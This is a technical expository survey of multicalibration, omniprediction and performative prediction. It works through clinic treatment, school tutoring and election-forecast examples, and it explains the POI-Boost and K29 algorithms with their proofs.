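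Multiaccuracy alone is a weak guarantee. If every patient has a 50% chance of infection, a predictor that assigns 0% or 100% at random will be about right on average in every large, simple group. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a range of conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, where the test c is group membership multiplied by a power of the forecast. Adding tests with the first power, where c = p for members of a group, is enough to rule out this kind of overconfidence.

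### One forecast for many losses

The clinic must decide whom to treat. Treatment cannot change whether the patient was infected on arrival, so y is fixed. Suppose the loss is 1 for a needless treatment and m for a missed infection. If the probability of infection is v, the expected loss is 1 − v with treatment and mv without it. The clinic should therefore treat when v is above 1/(1 + m).

If a missed infection is four times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold for treating is 20%, so treatment is the better choice at a forecast of 30%. Counting a needless treatment as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.7 with treatment and 1.2 without. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and at the same forecast it is better not to treat, because the expected loss is 0.7 with treatment and 0.3 without.

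This reasoning is right if the forecasts are the true probabilities, but calibration is enough to justify it in a weaker sense. Gopalan and Hu prove that when forecasts are calibrated, no other way of turning them into actions does better than taking them at face value, whatever the payoffs are. They also prove the converse, that if taking the forecasts at face value is always optimal in this sense, the forecasts are calibrated. The theorem covers only decisions based on the forecasts alone, so someone who also knows the patients' ages may be able to do better.

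A model trained to minimize one loss is usually much harder to reuse. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, where the probability of the outcome is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If missing a case and treating unnecessarily are equally bad, the best rule is to treat when x₁ is greater than x₂. If missing a case is four times as bad, the best rule is to treat when x₁ is greater than a quarter of x₂. These boundaries have different slopes, so making the first rule more or less strict cannot turn it into the second. Someone who knows the probability only has to change the threshold for treatment.

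This motivates their definition of an omnipredictor. Choose a collection of losses and a comparison class of decision rules h. For a loss ℓ, let k(v) be the action with the lowest expected loss if the probability is v. Then p is an omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss ℓ in the collection and every rule h in the class,

average of ℓ(y, k(p(x))) ≤ average of ℓ(y, h(x)) + ε.

The predictor p is fixed before anyone chooses the loss, while the rival h may be the best rule in the class for that loss. The true probabilities always satisfy this condition, but in general nobody can learn them from data, so the question is whether a predictor that can be learned also satisfies it.

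Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove that if p is multicalibrated with respect to the rules in the comparison class, it is an omnipredictor for every convex loss that doesn't change too steeply, including squared loss, logistic loss and losses that weight the two kinds of mistake differently. (Multicalibration here uses each rule h as the weight c, in place of group membership.) Roughly, among people with the same forecast, no rule in the class is correlated with the outcome, so none can do better than giving them all the same action. The result was unexpected because multicalibration came from research on fairness and its definition doesn't involve a loss. Multicalibration may not be enough if the losses are not convex, or if the comparison also includes yes-or-no rules made by applying a cutoff to the rules in the class.

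### Loss OI

The route from multicalibration to omniprediction is somewhat indirect. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a shorter one, which builds the tests from the losses themselves. For each loss ℓ and rival rule h, define

u(x, p, y) = ℓ(y, h(x)) − ℓ(y, k(p)).

This is the amount by which the rival's loss exceeds the loss from acting on the forecast. It can take values other than 0 and 1, so we compare its averages on real and modeled outcomes. A predictor satisfies Loss OI if these averages differ by at most ε for every ℓ and h.

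Loss OI implies omniprediction. For modeled outcomes, p is the true probability by construction, so k(p) is the best action for every person and the average of u cannot be negative. By Loss OI, the average of u for real outcomes is at most ε lower, so it is at least −ε, which is the omniprediction inequality.

Since u is the difference between two losses, it is enough for each loss to have about the same average on real and modeled outcomes. The rival's loss depends only on the features and the outcome, so the condition on it is a form of multiaccuracy. The loss from acting on the forecast depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so calibration is enough to match its averages. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues call the combination calibrated multiaccuracy. Achieving it takes little more computation than multiaccuracy alone and much less than the known methods for multicalibration. It is enough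 for squared and logistic loss, and for any loss if the rivals are yes-or-no rules. With a richer collection of tests, the method also covers nonconvex losses and rivals with many possible actions.

The clinic's forecasts satisfy calibrated multiaccuracy for the two age groups, although they are not multicalibrated. So no treatment rule based on age alone can achieve a lower loss than acting on the forecasts, whatever m is. When m = 4, acting on the forecasts means treating everyone, for an average loss of 0.5 per patient, while treating only one age group gives a loss of 1.25. When both errors are equally bad (m = 1), acting on the forecasts means treating the patients at 70%, for a loss of 0.3, while every rule based on age alone gives 0.5. The clinic can also calculate its losses of 0.5 and 0.3 from the forecasts before it learns who was infected, because calibration makes the modeled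 and real losses equal.

### What this adds to minimizing one loss

The clearest gain is that the designer doesn't have to know the loss in advance. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues point out that the same infection forecast may be used to decide both whether a person can go for a walk and whether they can work in a nursing home, and that future treatments will have costs nobody can foresee. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends omniprediction to losses that depend on the person, which could account for a treatment being riskier for older patients.

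The guarantee also doesn't require the true probabilities to have a particular form. Fitting a logistic regression and then choosing a threshold, a common way to get reusable forecasts, works well if the true probabilities follow a logistic curve but has no comparably strong guarantee if they don't. An omnipredictor does nearly as well as the best rule in the comparison class, or better, even if every rule in the class describes the world poorly.

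Finally, the forecasts are easier to interpret. Gopalan and Hu note that a model with the lowest squared loss in its class may give a 60% chance of rain and still be systematically wrong about days in September. Multicalibration rules this out if September is one of the groups.

### How much depends on the tests

The main objection is that the guarantee is only as strong as the tests and the comparison class. With m = 4, the clinic could treat everyone except the younger patients with a forecast of 30%, only 10% of whom are infected. This would lower the average loss per patient from 0.5 to 0.375. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule because it uses the forecast as well as age.

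Like the school district's forecast of 90% for every student, a forecast of 50% for every patient in the clinic would be calibrated but uninformative. It would also be multicalibrated for the two age groups, which the forecasts of 30% and 70% are not. Yet if both kinds of error carry the same loss, it leads to an average loss of 0.5 per patient, against 0.3 for the forecasts of 30% and 70%. Passing more of the chosen tests therefore doesn't make a predictor more useful, unless the tests include the informative features.

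Even a fairly rich collection of tests may miss a simple pattern. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) considers a random string of bits, with y = 1 if the number of ones is odd. Someone who reads the whole string can predict y perfectly, but missing a single bit leaves them no better off than guessing. A constant forecast of one half is multicalibrated with respect to the individual bits and is an omnipredictor against every rule that copies one bit.

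Loss minimization has the same weakness. Among forecasts that are a fixed number plus a multiple of one bit, the constant one half also has the lowest squared loss. Gopalan and Hu point out that a high squared loss doesn't show whether the outcome is random or just too complex for the chosen class. Dwork and colleagues accept that OI can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient test will detect, and they regard this as a limit on what anyone can learn from observation.

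They are more hopeful when the problem is missing information. A person's genome identifies them almost uniquely but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. If a lender later obtains better data, it can add new features and tests and resume correcting the old predictor. Each substantial correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities, so only a limited number of corrections can be necessary.

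Omniprediction has a further weakness that Loss OI avoids, which is that an omnipredictor can support good decisions without being right even on average. In the example with the bits, suppose the predictor reports 1 when the number of ones is odd and one half when it is even. Casacuberta and colleagues show that this is still an omnipredictor, because moving a forecast toward the truth never increases the expected loss of acting on it. But the average forecast is 75%, while the outcome occurs only half the time.

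Loss OI doesn't allow this. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that loss OI is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy, under a mild condition on the losses and the comparison class. This settles a question open since 2023, and it matters for anyone who wants to get information from the forecasts as well as act on them.

The choice of tests matters even for calibration alone. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common types of case, one where the outcome never occurs and one where it always does. Forecasting 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. Calibration error is usually measured as the average gap between a forecast and the frequency of the outcome among cases with that forecast. By this measure, changing the forecasts to 49.9% and 50.1% raises the error from 0 to 0.499, because the measure allows tests that change abruptly at 50%. If the tests must vary smoothly with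 the forecast, the error stays close to zero. Gopalan and Hu want a measure that is useful for decisions, easy to estimate, stable under small changes and applicable beyond yes-or-no outcomes, but they report that no existing measure has all four properties.

All of these comparisons use a single set of records. The clinic can calculate the loss from any treatment rule, including rules that nobody used, because each patient was already infected or not when the forecast was made. If treatment could change the forecast outcome, the records would show only what happened under the decisions the clinic made.

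## Performative omniprediction: learning how outcomes respond to each decision

Kim and Perdomo extend omniprediction to decisions that change outcomes. Their predictor, p̃(x, ŷ), models the response map p*(x, ŷ) by giving each person a separate probability for every available decision, rather than the single probability an ordinary predictor gives. Like the separate mortality forecasts in Hudson's example, each probability is for the outcome under a particular decision, so making that decision does not make the probability wrong.

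### A decision rule for each loss

In this setting a loss ℓ(x, ŷ, y) can depend on the person, the decision and the outcome. Under the model, decision ŷ has the expected loss

ℓ(x, ŷ, 0) + p̃(x, ŷ) · [ℓ(x, ŷ, 1) − ℓ(x, ŷ, 0)].

Let f_ℓ be the rule that gives each person the decision with the lowest expected loss. This rule is easy to compute. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that with two possible decisions, it takes only four evaluations of the loss per person. The same model can be used to compute the rule for a new loss.

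For example, let the loss be 1 if a student fails to graduate, plus c if the school provides a tutor. The rule assigns a tutor whenever tutoring raises the modeled chance of graduating by more than c. Suppose a tutor would raise one student's chance from 60% to 90% and a classmate's from 30% to 40%. If c is 0.2, only the first student gets a tutor, and if c is 0.05, both do. A warning system that ranked students by risk would put the classmate first because the classmate is less likely to graduate, even though the first student would gain more from tutoring.

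A predictor p̃ is a performative omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss ℓ in a chosen collection and every rule h in a comparison class,

performative risk of f_ℓ ≤ performative risk of h + ε.

The people are the same on both sides, but their outcomes depend on which rule is used. So for every loss ℓ in the collection, f_ℓ must be performatively optimal up to ε.

The true response map satisfies this definition with no error, just as the true probabilities do in Gopalan and colleagues' original version. Nobody can expect to learn the true map, so the question is again whether a simpler model is enough. Kim and Perdomo consider this a more ambitious goal than ordinary omniprediction, where most losses reward accuracy in some form. In the performative setting, one loss may reward graduation and another dropout, and a single model must support the best decisions for both.

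### Two conditions and a short proof

For any decision rule h, let R(h) be its average loss on real outcomes, which occur with probability p*(x, h(x)). This is its performative risk. Let M(h) be its average loss on modeled outcomes, which occur with probability p̃(x, h(x)). Kim and Perdomo require the two to be close in two situations:

- Performative OI: |M(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε for every loss in the collection and every rule h in the comparison class.
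- Performative decision OI: |M(f_ℓ) − R(f_ℓ)| ≤ ε for every loss ℓ in the collection.

Performative OI means that the model estimates the loss of every rival rule approximately correctly, and performative decision OI means that it does the same for the rules it recommends. The formulas are nearly identical, but the recommended rules f_ℓ come from the model, so correcting the model can change them.

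The proof adapts Gopalan and colleagues' argument for Loss OI and has three steps. For any loss ℓ and any rival h,

R(f_ℓ) ≤ M(f_ℓ) + ε ≤ M(h) + ε ≤ R(h) + 2ε.

The first inequality follows from performative decision OI. The second holds because f_ℓ gives every person the decision with the lowest modeled loss, so no rule has a lower modeled loss on average. The last follows from performative OI. A model that satisfies both conditions with error ε is therefore a performative omnipredictor with error 2ε.

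The proof needs each condition to hold in only one direction, so it tolerates errors in the other. The model must not overestimate how well its recommended rules perform or underestimate how well the alternatives perform.

### An example where the features and decisions interact

Kim and Perdomo illustrate the problem with a small example in which x and ŷ are each +1 or −1, the two values of x are equally common, and

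p*(x, ŷ) = ½ + βxŷ, with β between 0 and ½.

Suppose that students with x = +1 learn better in groups and students with x = −1 learn better alone. The school can offer group tutoring (ŷ = +1) or individual tutoring (ŷ = −1). With β = 0.1, a student has a 60% chance of graduating if they get the tutoring that suits them and a 40% chance if they get the other kind.

The collection contains two losses, 1 − y, which is lowest when a student graduates (y = 1), and y, which is lowest when the student does not (y = 0). The comparison class contains two rules, h₊(x) = x, which gives every student the suitable kind of tutoring, and h₋(x) = −x, which gives every student the unsuitable kind. The best rule is h₊ for the loss 1 − y and h₋ for the loss y, so an omnipredictor must contain enough information to recover both.

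An obvious approach is to assign tutoring at random, record who graduates and fit a logistic regression

p(x, ŷ) = 1/(1 + e^−(ax + bŷ + c)),

where a, b and c are numbers to be estimated. This fails completely. Half of the students with x = +1 graduate, because half of them received the tutoring that suits them, and the same is true of the students with x = −1. Half of the students in each kind of tutoring also graduate. Neither x nor ŷ is informative without the other, so the best fit is a = b = c = 0, and the model gives 50% in every case.

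Adding a term for the product xŷ would solve the problem here. But this requires knowing which interaction matters, and in a real school there might be hundreds of features and a far more complicated response.

The table compares the true probabilities with the logistic model and with another faulty model, which shows why both conditions are necessary.

| Student and tutoring | True probability | Logistic model | Lopsided model |
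|---|---|---|---|
| x = +1, group | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| x = +1, individual | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| x = −1, group | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| x = −1, individual | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The logistic model can satisfy performative decision OI. It gives the school no reason to prefer either kind of tutoring, and if the school breaks ties by choosing group tutoring for everyone, half of the students graduate, as the model predicts. But the model overestimates the loss of h₊. Under the loss 1 − y, the real loss of h₊ is 0.4 and the modeled loss is 0.5, which violates performative OI for any ε below 0.1.

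Performative OI would also rule out the false claim in Hudson's example that extra care is deadly, as long as the comparison class contains a rule that gives the extra care. Checking the claim requires data on patients who received that care.

The lopsided model has the opposite fault, since it satisfies performative OI exactly but badly violates performative decision OI. Under h₊ it predicts that 60% of students will graduate (the average of 100% and 20%), and under h₋ it predicts 40% (the average of 0% and 80%). Both predictions are correct. But for the loss 1 − y it recommends group tutoring for everyone and predicts that 90% will graduate. Only 50% do, which is worse than the 60% under h₊. The violation is the gap between the modeled loss of 0.1 and the real loss of 0.5. This problem is fairly general, because a rule that picks the most favorable prediction for each person tends to pick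 predictions that are too optimistic.

### POI-Boost

Kim and Perdomo give an algorithm, POI-Boost, that finds a model satisfying both conditions. It works as follows:

1. Set p̃(x, ŷ) to ½ for every person and every decision.
2. Audit the model by looking for a loss ℓ and a rule h for which M(h) and R(h) differ by at least ε. Check both the rules in the comparison class and the model's current recommendations f_ℓ.
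3. If there is such a pair, correct the model's entry for the decision that h gives each person, leave the entries for other decisions alone, and go back to step 2.
4. If there is no such pair, stop.

To see how the correction works, let d(x) = ℓ(x, h(x), 1) − ℓ(x, h(x), 0), the amount by which the loss is higher when the outcome is 1. The error found by the audit is

err = M(h) − R(h) = the average of [p̃(x, h(x)) − p*(x, h(x))] · d(x).

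The algorithm replaces p̃(x, h(x)) with p̃(x, h(x)) − η · d(x), where η is the step size, and moves any result outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it. The right step size is

η = ε · sign(err)/ℓmax²,

where ℓmax is the largest possible loss and sign(err) is +1 or −1.

In the tutoring example, ℓmax is 1. Let ε be 0.05, and suppose the audit begins with the loss 1 − y and the rule h₊. The modeled loss is 0.5 and the real loss is 0.4, so err is 0.1 and η is 0.05. Since d is −1, the correction raises the model's probability for suitable tutoring from 50% to 55%. The losses still differ by 0.05, which is enough to require another correction, so the next round raises the probability to 60%. Two similar rounds with h₋ lower the probability for unsuitable tutoring to 40%, which makes the model exactly right.

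The audit could also have begun with the opposite loss, y. Its modeled value under h₊ is 0.5 and its real value is 0.6, so err is −0.1. But d is now +1, so the correction again raises the probability from 50% to 55%. One model can support contradictory goals because losses that rank the outcomes in opposite order still require the same correction to the probability.

### Why the algorithm stops

The argument that POI-Boost must stop uses a potential, a quantity that starts out limited, cannot become negative and falls by at least a fixed amount in each round. Here it is the squared distance between the model and the true response map:

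Φ = the average over people of the sum over decisions of [p̃(x, ŷ) − p*(x, ŷ)]².

Nobody can calculate Φ, because p* is unknown, but it is possible to limit how it changes. Expanding the square shows that a correction changes Φ by at most

−2η · err + η² · ℓmax².

(Moving a result back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring it closer to p*.) With the step size above, and since err is at least ε in size, this is at most

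−2ε²/ℓmax² + ε²/ℓmax² = −ε²/ℓmax².

With N available decisions, Φ is at most N at the start, so there can be at most Nℓmax²/ε² corrections. The limit can be tightened to a quarter of this, because every entry starts at ½ and is at most ½ away from its true value. In the example, the general bound is 800 corrections, but four were enough, reducing Φ from 0.02 to 0.0125, 0.01, 0.0025 and then 0.

Kim and Perdomo print a different step size, −ε · sign(err)/ℓmax, which doesn't fit their update. The minus sign moves the model in the wrong direction. In the first round of the example, it would lower the probability for suitable tutoring from 50% to 45%, although the truth is 60%. The scaling is also wrong unless ℓmax is 1. Even with the sign corrected, the change in Φ could be as high as −2ε²/ℓmax + ε², which is positive if ℓmax is greater than 2. The corrected step size gives exactly the bound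 they report, so the mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but it does affect anyone who implements the algorithm as printed.

The argument makes no assumption about how outcomes respond to decisions, unlike the guarantees for repeated retraining and for Miller and colleagues' two-stage method. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which studies how to detect outcome performativity, describes other work that assumes people with similar features respond similarly to the same prediction. POI-Boost allows responses to be abrupt and to differ arbitrarily from person to person. It does need a way to estimate R(h) for many rules. Kim and Perdomo estimate it from an experiment that assigns decisions at random, so nobody has to deploy each rule to find out how it performs.

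Except in simple cases like the tutoring example, the final model usually differs from the true response map. The algorithm stops once the audit finds no error of size ε, and errors that don't affect the loss of any tested rule can remain.

### When the losses are not known in advance

The designer doesn't always have to list the losses individually. Many losses, such as the school's loss for any value of c, depend only on the decision and the outcome. For bounded losses of this kind, Kim and Perdomo show that a version of multiaccuracy implies performative OI.

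For each rule in the comparison class and each decision, performative multiaccuracy requires the model to be right on average about how the people who receive that decision under the rule would respond to it. More exactly, this group's total error, divided by the size of the whole population, must be at most ε. If there are two decisions and the losses lie between 0 and 1, the modeled and real losses of every rule in the class then differ by at most 2ε. With more decisions, this limit grows in proportion to their number.

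A similar condition, decision calibration, covers the model's own recommendations. It requires the model to be right on average about the people who receive each decision under f_ℓ, for every loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome. In ordinary prediction, calibration is enough because the best action depends on one probability. Here the best action depends on a separate probability for each decision, and searching for violations can take much more computation.

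### Changes in who is being predicted

The guarantee so far concerns a fixed population. A district that builds a model from this year's students will want to use it next year, when the mix of students may differ.

Suppose the comparison class for the earlier logistic model, which predicts 50% in every case, contains only two rules, group tutoring for everyone and individual tutoring for everyone. While the two types of student are equally common, either rule leads to a graduation rate of 50%, so the model satisfies both conditions exactly. If 80% of next year's students learn better in groups, group tutoring for everyone would lead to a graduation rate of 56%, and individual tutoring for everyone would lead to 44%. The model would still predict 50% for both, so the school might well choose the worse rule.

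Kim and Perdomo deal with this by adapting universal adaptability, an idea from statistical estimation. Let ω(x) be the share of people with features x in the new population, divided by their share in the old one. In the example, ω is 1.6 for students who learn better in groups (0.8/0.5) and 0.4 for the others (0.2/0.5). The average of any loss ℓ in the new population equals the average of ω(x) · ℓ in the old one. Giving some of this year's students more weight therefore makes it possible to test a model for next year's population.

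Before training, the designer chooses a set of weightings ω that represent plausible changes and adds the reweighted versions of every loss to the collection. A model that satisfies both conditions for this larger collection is a performative omnipredictor for each new population and for any mixture of them. The constant 50% model would fail because, for group tutoring and the loss 1 − y, the reweighted loss is 0.44 on real outcomes and 0.5 on modeled ones.

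The school doesn't need to know which of these populations it has. Multiplying all of one student's losses by the same positive number doesn't change which decision has the lowest loss, so the recommended rule f_ℓ is the same for every weighting. Kim and Perdomo see this as moving the technical burden from the system's user to its designer.

Universal adaptability covers only changes in the student population that have outside causes, such as a new housing development that brings different families into the district. Each kind of student must respond to each decision as before, and the new population cannot include kinds of student absent from the old one. Kinds that were rare in the old population are allowed, but they increase the data and computation required. If the predictions themselves change who enrolls, the guarantee no longer applies. Kim and Perdomo remark that when predictions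 affect both features and outcomes, it is not obvious what stable property of the world a model should capture.

### Choosing between forecasting and steering after training

The main argument for performative omniprediction is that it lets the people who make the decisions choose the goal. Ordinary omniprediction already separates forecasting from deciding how to act on a forecast, as *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes, but the separation is worth more when decisions change outcomes. If a district becomes more concerned about the cost of tutoring, it only has to increase c and recalculate the recommendations, without collecting new data.

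A district administrator could also compare the likely results of several values of c before choosing one. Performative decision OI guarantees that the modeled loss of each recommended rule is within ε of its real loss. The number of tutors a rule requires is known in advance, so the model also predicts the graduation rate to within ε.

But Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that changing the loss after training requires a model that is good enough for every combination of person and decision that the new loss might make relevant. Whether the model is good enough depends on how the designer trained it. The guarantee also covers only losses in the chosen collection and comparisons with rules in the chosen class. If a district later adopts a loss that depends on family income, and the collection contained nothing like it, the recommendations may be poor. The earlier objection that OI is only as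 strong as its tests therefore applies here too.

A performative omnipredictor also leaves the choice of which forecast to publish to the user's loss function. In the exam example, where the decision is a published forecast, a user with a perfect model of the students' responses would publish 0% if they chose squared loss and 100% if they chose the loss 1 − y. Both forecasts would be false, even though the model accurately predicts the effect of publishing each one.

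### Is this a contextual bandit under another name?

Kim and Perdomo accept that this is a familiar kind of problem, called a contextual bandit problem. In these problems, a learner receives some information about a case (the context), chooses an action and receives a reward, but doesn't find out the rewards of the other actions. Here, a person's features are the context, the decision is the action, and a low loss is a high reward. Kim and Perdomo also note that their method for evaluating many rules with one randomized experiment is well known in research on contextual bandits.

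Modeling the outcome of every possible action is also not new. *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (2020) considers three kinds of model for deciding who should receive a treatment: those that predict the outcome under each treatment, those that predict only the difference a treatment makes, and those that predict only which treatment is best. It concludes that predicting outcomes is the most general approach, because one can calculate the differences and the best treatment from the outcomes, but cannot calculate the outcomes from either of those. The case for modeling the response map is similar.

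Kim and Perdomo give two answers. One is that the bandit description hides the most interesting part of the problem. A reward combines an outcome and the value someone places on it into a single number. This obscures that many losses can apply to the same outcome, and that some favor accurate forecasts while others favor changing what happens. The argument seems right, but it is mainly a reason to record outcomes as well as rewards, which anyone running a bandit algorithm could do.

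Their other answer is that performative problems provide more information than bandit problems do. They cite *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), which studies a learner that deploys a series of models and tries to keep its total excess loss low. The learner can use the data from each deployment to calculate how other models would have performed on the same population, so the bound on its excess loss depends on the complexity of the population's response rather than that of the reward.

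This answer is only partly convincing for outcome performativity. If a student receives a tutor and graduates, the school can calculate the loss of that decision under any loss function, so the outcome is more informative than a reward. But the school still doesn't know whether the student would have graduated without a tutor, which is the central difficulty in a bandit problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Jagadeesan and colleagues can draw conclusions about undeployed models because their work assumes that similar models lead to similar data. Kim and Perdomo make no such assumption.

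A district could also get a similar guarantee more directly, without an omnipredictor. The randomized experiment that Kim and Perdomo use for training is large enough to estimate the loss of every rule in the comparison class under every loss in the collection. If the district kept the experiment's records, it could search the class for the best rule each time its goals changed.

One advantage of the omnipredictor is convenience. A state agency could train one model and give it to many school districts, which would not need the original records or have to repeat the search. The recommended rules can also do better than every rule in the comparison class, since they don't have to belong to it. The more important advantage, as in ordinary prediction, is that the guarantee holds even if the model has the wrong form. In the tutoring example, logistic regression missed the effect of the decision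 entirely, but any model that satisfies both of Kim and Perdomo's conditions gives recommendations nearly as good as the best rule in the comparison class.

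## Performative multicalibration: forecasts that match the outcomes they cause

A performative omnipredictor helps someone choose among decisions, but it doesn't determine which number to publish, and many forecasts are made mainly to be published. A pollster who announces a candidate's expected share of the vote wants the number to be right after voters have read it. Perdomo's goal is to find forecasts that match the outcomes they cause.

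### An old question about public forecasts

Economists have long doubted that a public forecast can match the outcome it causes. Perdomo traces the doubt to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. If a ministry predicts a wheat shortage, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent the shortage.

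Herbert Simon, in a 1954 paper on election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), proved that a public forecast can allow for people's reactions to it and still be right. Suppose some voters stay at home when their candidate looks safe, so that a published forecast of p leads to a vote share of 0.65 − 0.25p. A forecast of 60% would then lead to a share of 50%, but a forecast of 52% would be exactly right.

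Such a number exists for any continuous response. Let g(p) be the outcome that follows a forecast of p, and consider the gap g(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no candidate gets less than 0% of the vote, and at p = 1 it cannot be positive. If g has no jumps, the gap must be zero somewhere between, and the forecast is right at that point. (With several forecasts at once, such as the shares of five parties, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same work.)

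The argument fails if there is even a single jump. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted mortality is over 70%, which lowers their mortality from 90% to 20%. The gap is positive for forecasts up to 70% and negative for higher ones, so it is never zero. Jumps like this can arise whenever people act on a forecast by comparing it with a cutoff, as schools and hospitals often do.

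The 1954 proofs also don't show how to find a correct forecast. The forecaster usually doesn't know g, which may differ from person to person. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied richer economic models of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### What the forecasts must satisfy

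Perdomo makes the problem solvable by letting the forecaster choose forecasts at random and requiring only that they pass a chosen collection of tests, rather than be exactly right for every person.

A randomized predictor f gives each person a probability distribution over forecasts. The forecaster draws a forecast p from f(x) and publishes it, and the outcome y then occurs with probability p*(x, p). The predictor is performatively multicalibrated with error ε if, for every test c in the collection,

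|average of c(x, p) · (y − p)| ≤ ε.

This is the ordinary outcome indistinguishability condition, except that the outcomes are those the published forecasts bring about. If the collection contains only the constant test c = 1, the forecasts must be right on average, which is what Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, asked for. Adding a test for each school in a district requires the forecasts to be right on average within each school. If the collection contained every bounded test, each forecast would have to be a fixed point.

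For yes-or-no outcomes, the condition again means that no test can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn with the published probabilities. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only these records might conclude that the predictor had no influence on events and was simply very good.

The setting is in some ways broader than Kim and Perdomo's. They consider yes-or-no outcomes and a finite list of decisions, while here forecasts and outcomes can be any numbers between 0 and 1. The way outcomes respond to forecasts can be discontinuous at any point. The main remaining restriction is that forecasts cannot change people's features.

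### Treating the public as an adversary

To find such a predictor, Perdomo solves a seemingly harder problem, a game with many rounds. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule that turns features into forecasts. An adversary who knows the rule then chooses the next person's features and outcome, trying to make the forecasts fail the tests. An algorithm for the forecaster is online multicalibrated if, whatever the adversary does, the total of c(x, p) · (y − p) grows more slowly than the number of rounds for every test c. The average per round then shrinks toward zero.

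The guarantee holds against this adversary, who can react to forecasts in any way. It therefore also holds when real people react to them, and the forecaster doesn't have to know or assume anything about how they will respond.

The algorithm changes its rule from round to round, so Perdomo uses a standard method called online-to-batch conversion to turn the sequence of rules into a single predictor. The forecaster saves the rules f₁, …, fₙ from n rounds, and for each new person picks one at random and publishes its forecast.

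To see why this works, fix a test and let eᵢ be the expected error of rule fᵢ on a new person. The expected error of the random choice is the average of the eᵢ. The forecaster can't observe the eᵢ, but it did observe each rule's error on one person. It committed to fᵢ before that person arrived, so the observed error is eᵢ plus a chance deviation that is zero on average. Over many rounds these deviations largely cancel, like the wins and losses in a series of fair bets. The online guarantee keeps the average observed error small, so the average of the eᵢ must be small too.

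This argument requires people to react only to the number they receive. A student who gets a forecast of 40% from an early rule must respond as they would to 40% from a late one. If students learned over time to ignore the forecasts, the saved rules would no longer have the effects they had during the game.

### K29, step by step

Perdomo's main example of an online algorithm is K29, which comes from *Defensive forecasting*, a 2005 paper by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer. Its name refers to a 1929 proof by Andrey Kolmogorov. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the general approach as a kind of bookkeeping, in which the forecaster corrects past mistakes without trying to foresee the future.

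A betting game makes the idea easier to understand. In the version described by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, a player called Skeptic tries to make money from any disagreement between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose Skeptic responds to a forecast p with a stake S(p) and wins S(p) · (y − p). A positive stake is a bet on the event, and a negative stake is a bet against it. If the stake varies continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always prevent Skeptic from winning:

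- If S(1) is zero or positive, publish 1. Skeptic cannot win a bet on an event at a price of 1.
- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, publish 0. Skeptic cannot win a bet against an event whose forecast is already 0.
- Otherwise the stake is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero at some forecast between them. Publish that forecast, and Skeptic wins nothing.

The last step resembles the fixed-point argument of 1954, but it requires Skeptic's stake to be continuous rather than the public's response. The forecaster cannot control whether the public's response is continuous, but in K29 the stake depends on tests that the forecaster chooses.

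With a finite collection of tests, K29 works as follows:

1. For each test c, keep a running total E(c) of c(x, p) · (y − p) over all past cases.
2. When a person with features x arrives, let S(p) be the sum over all tests of E(c) · c(x, p).
3. Choose the forecast by the three rules above. To find a point where S(p) = 0, repeatedly halve the interval that contains it.
4. Publish the forecast, observe the outcome and update the totals.

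The stake S(p) is positive if the event has happened more often than forecast in similar cases, and negative if less often. Vovk explains the intuition for a close variant of the algorithm in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* (2007). The algorithm picks a forecast for which its past forecasts were unbiased in similar cases, where similarity depends on both the features and the forecast. For very large or infinite collections of tests, a function called a kernel measures this similarity, so the algorithm doesn't have to store a total for every test.

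The proof follows the sum of the squares of the totals E(c). One more case changes this sum by

2 · (y − p) · S(p) + (y − p)² · (sum of c(x, p)² over all tests).

The first term is twice Skeptic's winnings, so it is never positive. If there are N tests with values between −1 and 1, the second term is at most N. After n cases the sum of squares is therefore at most nN, so no total exceeds √(nN) and no average error exceeds √(N/n).

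### A run by hand

With only the constant test, S(p) is the number of times the event has happened minus the sum of the forecasts, so it doesn't depend on p. S starts at zero, so K29 forecasts 1 until the event fails to happen, which lowers S to −1. K29 then forecasts 0 until the event happens, which brings S back to zero. For example, if the outcomes are yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, the forecasts are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

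After the first round, the algorithm repeats the last outcome. Its total error is never more than 1, so after T rounds the average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency of the event. Perdomo and Recht note that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/(2T). But the individual forecasts are poor. If the event is the toss of a fair coin, they are wrong half the time, and their average squared loss is 0.5, twice that of always forecasting 50%.

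The same thing happens when forecasts influence the outcome. In the earlier exam example, students pass with probability 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p. With the constant test alone, K29 would in the long run forecast 1 for 40% of students and 0 for the rest. The average forecast would match the 40% pass rate, but only 70% of the students with a forecast of 1 would pass, and 20% of those with a forecast of 0 would pass too.

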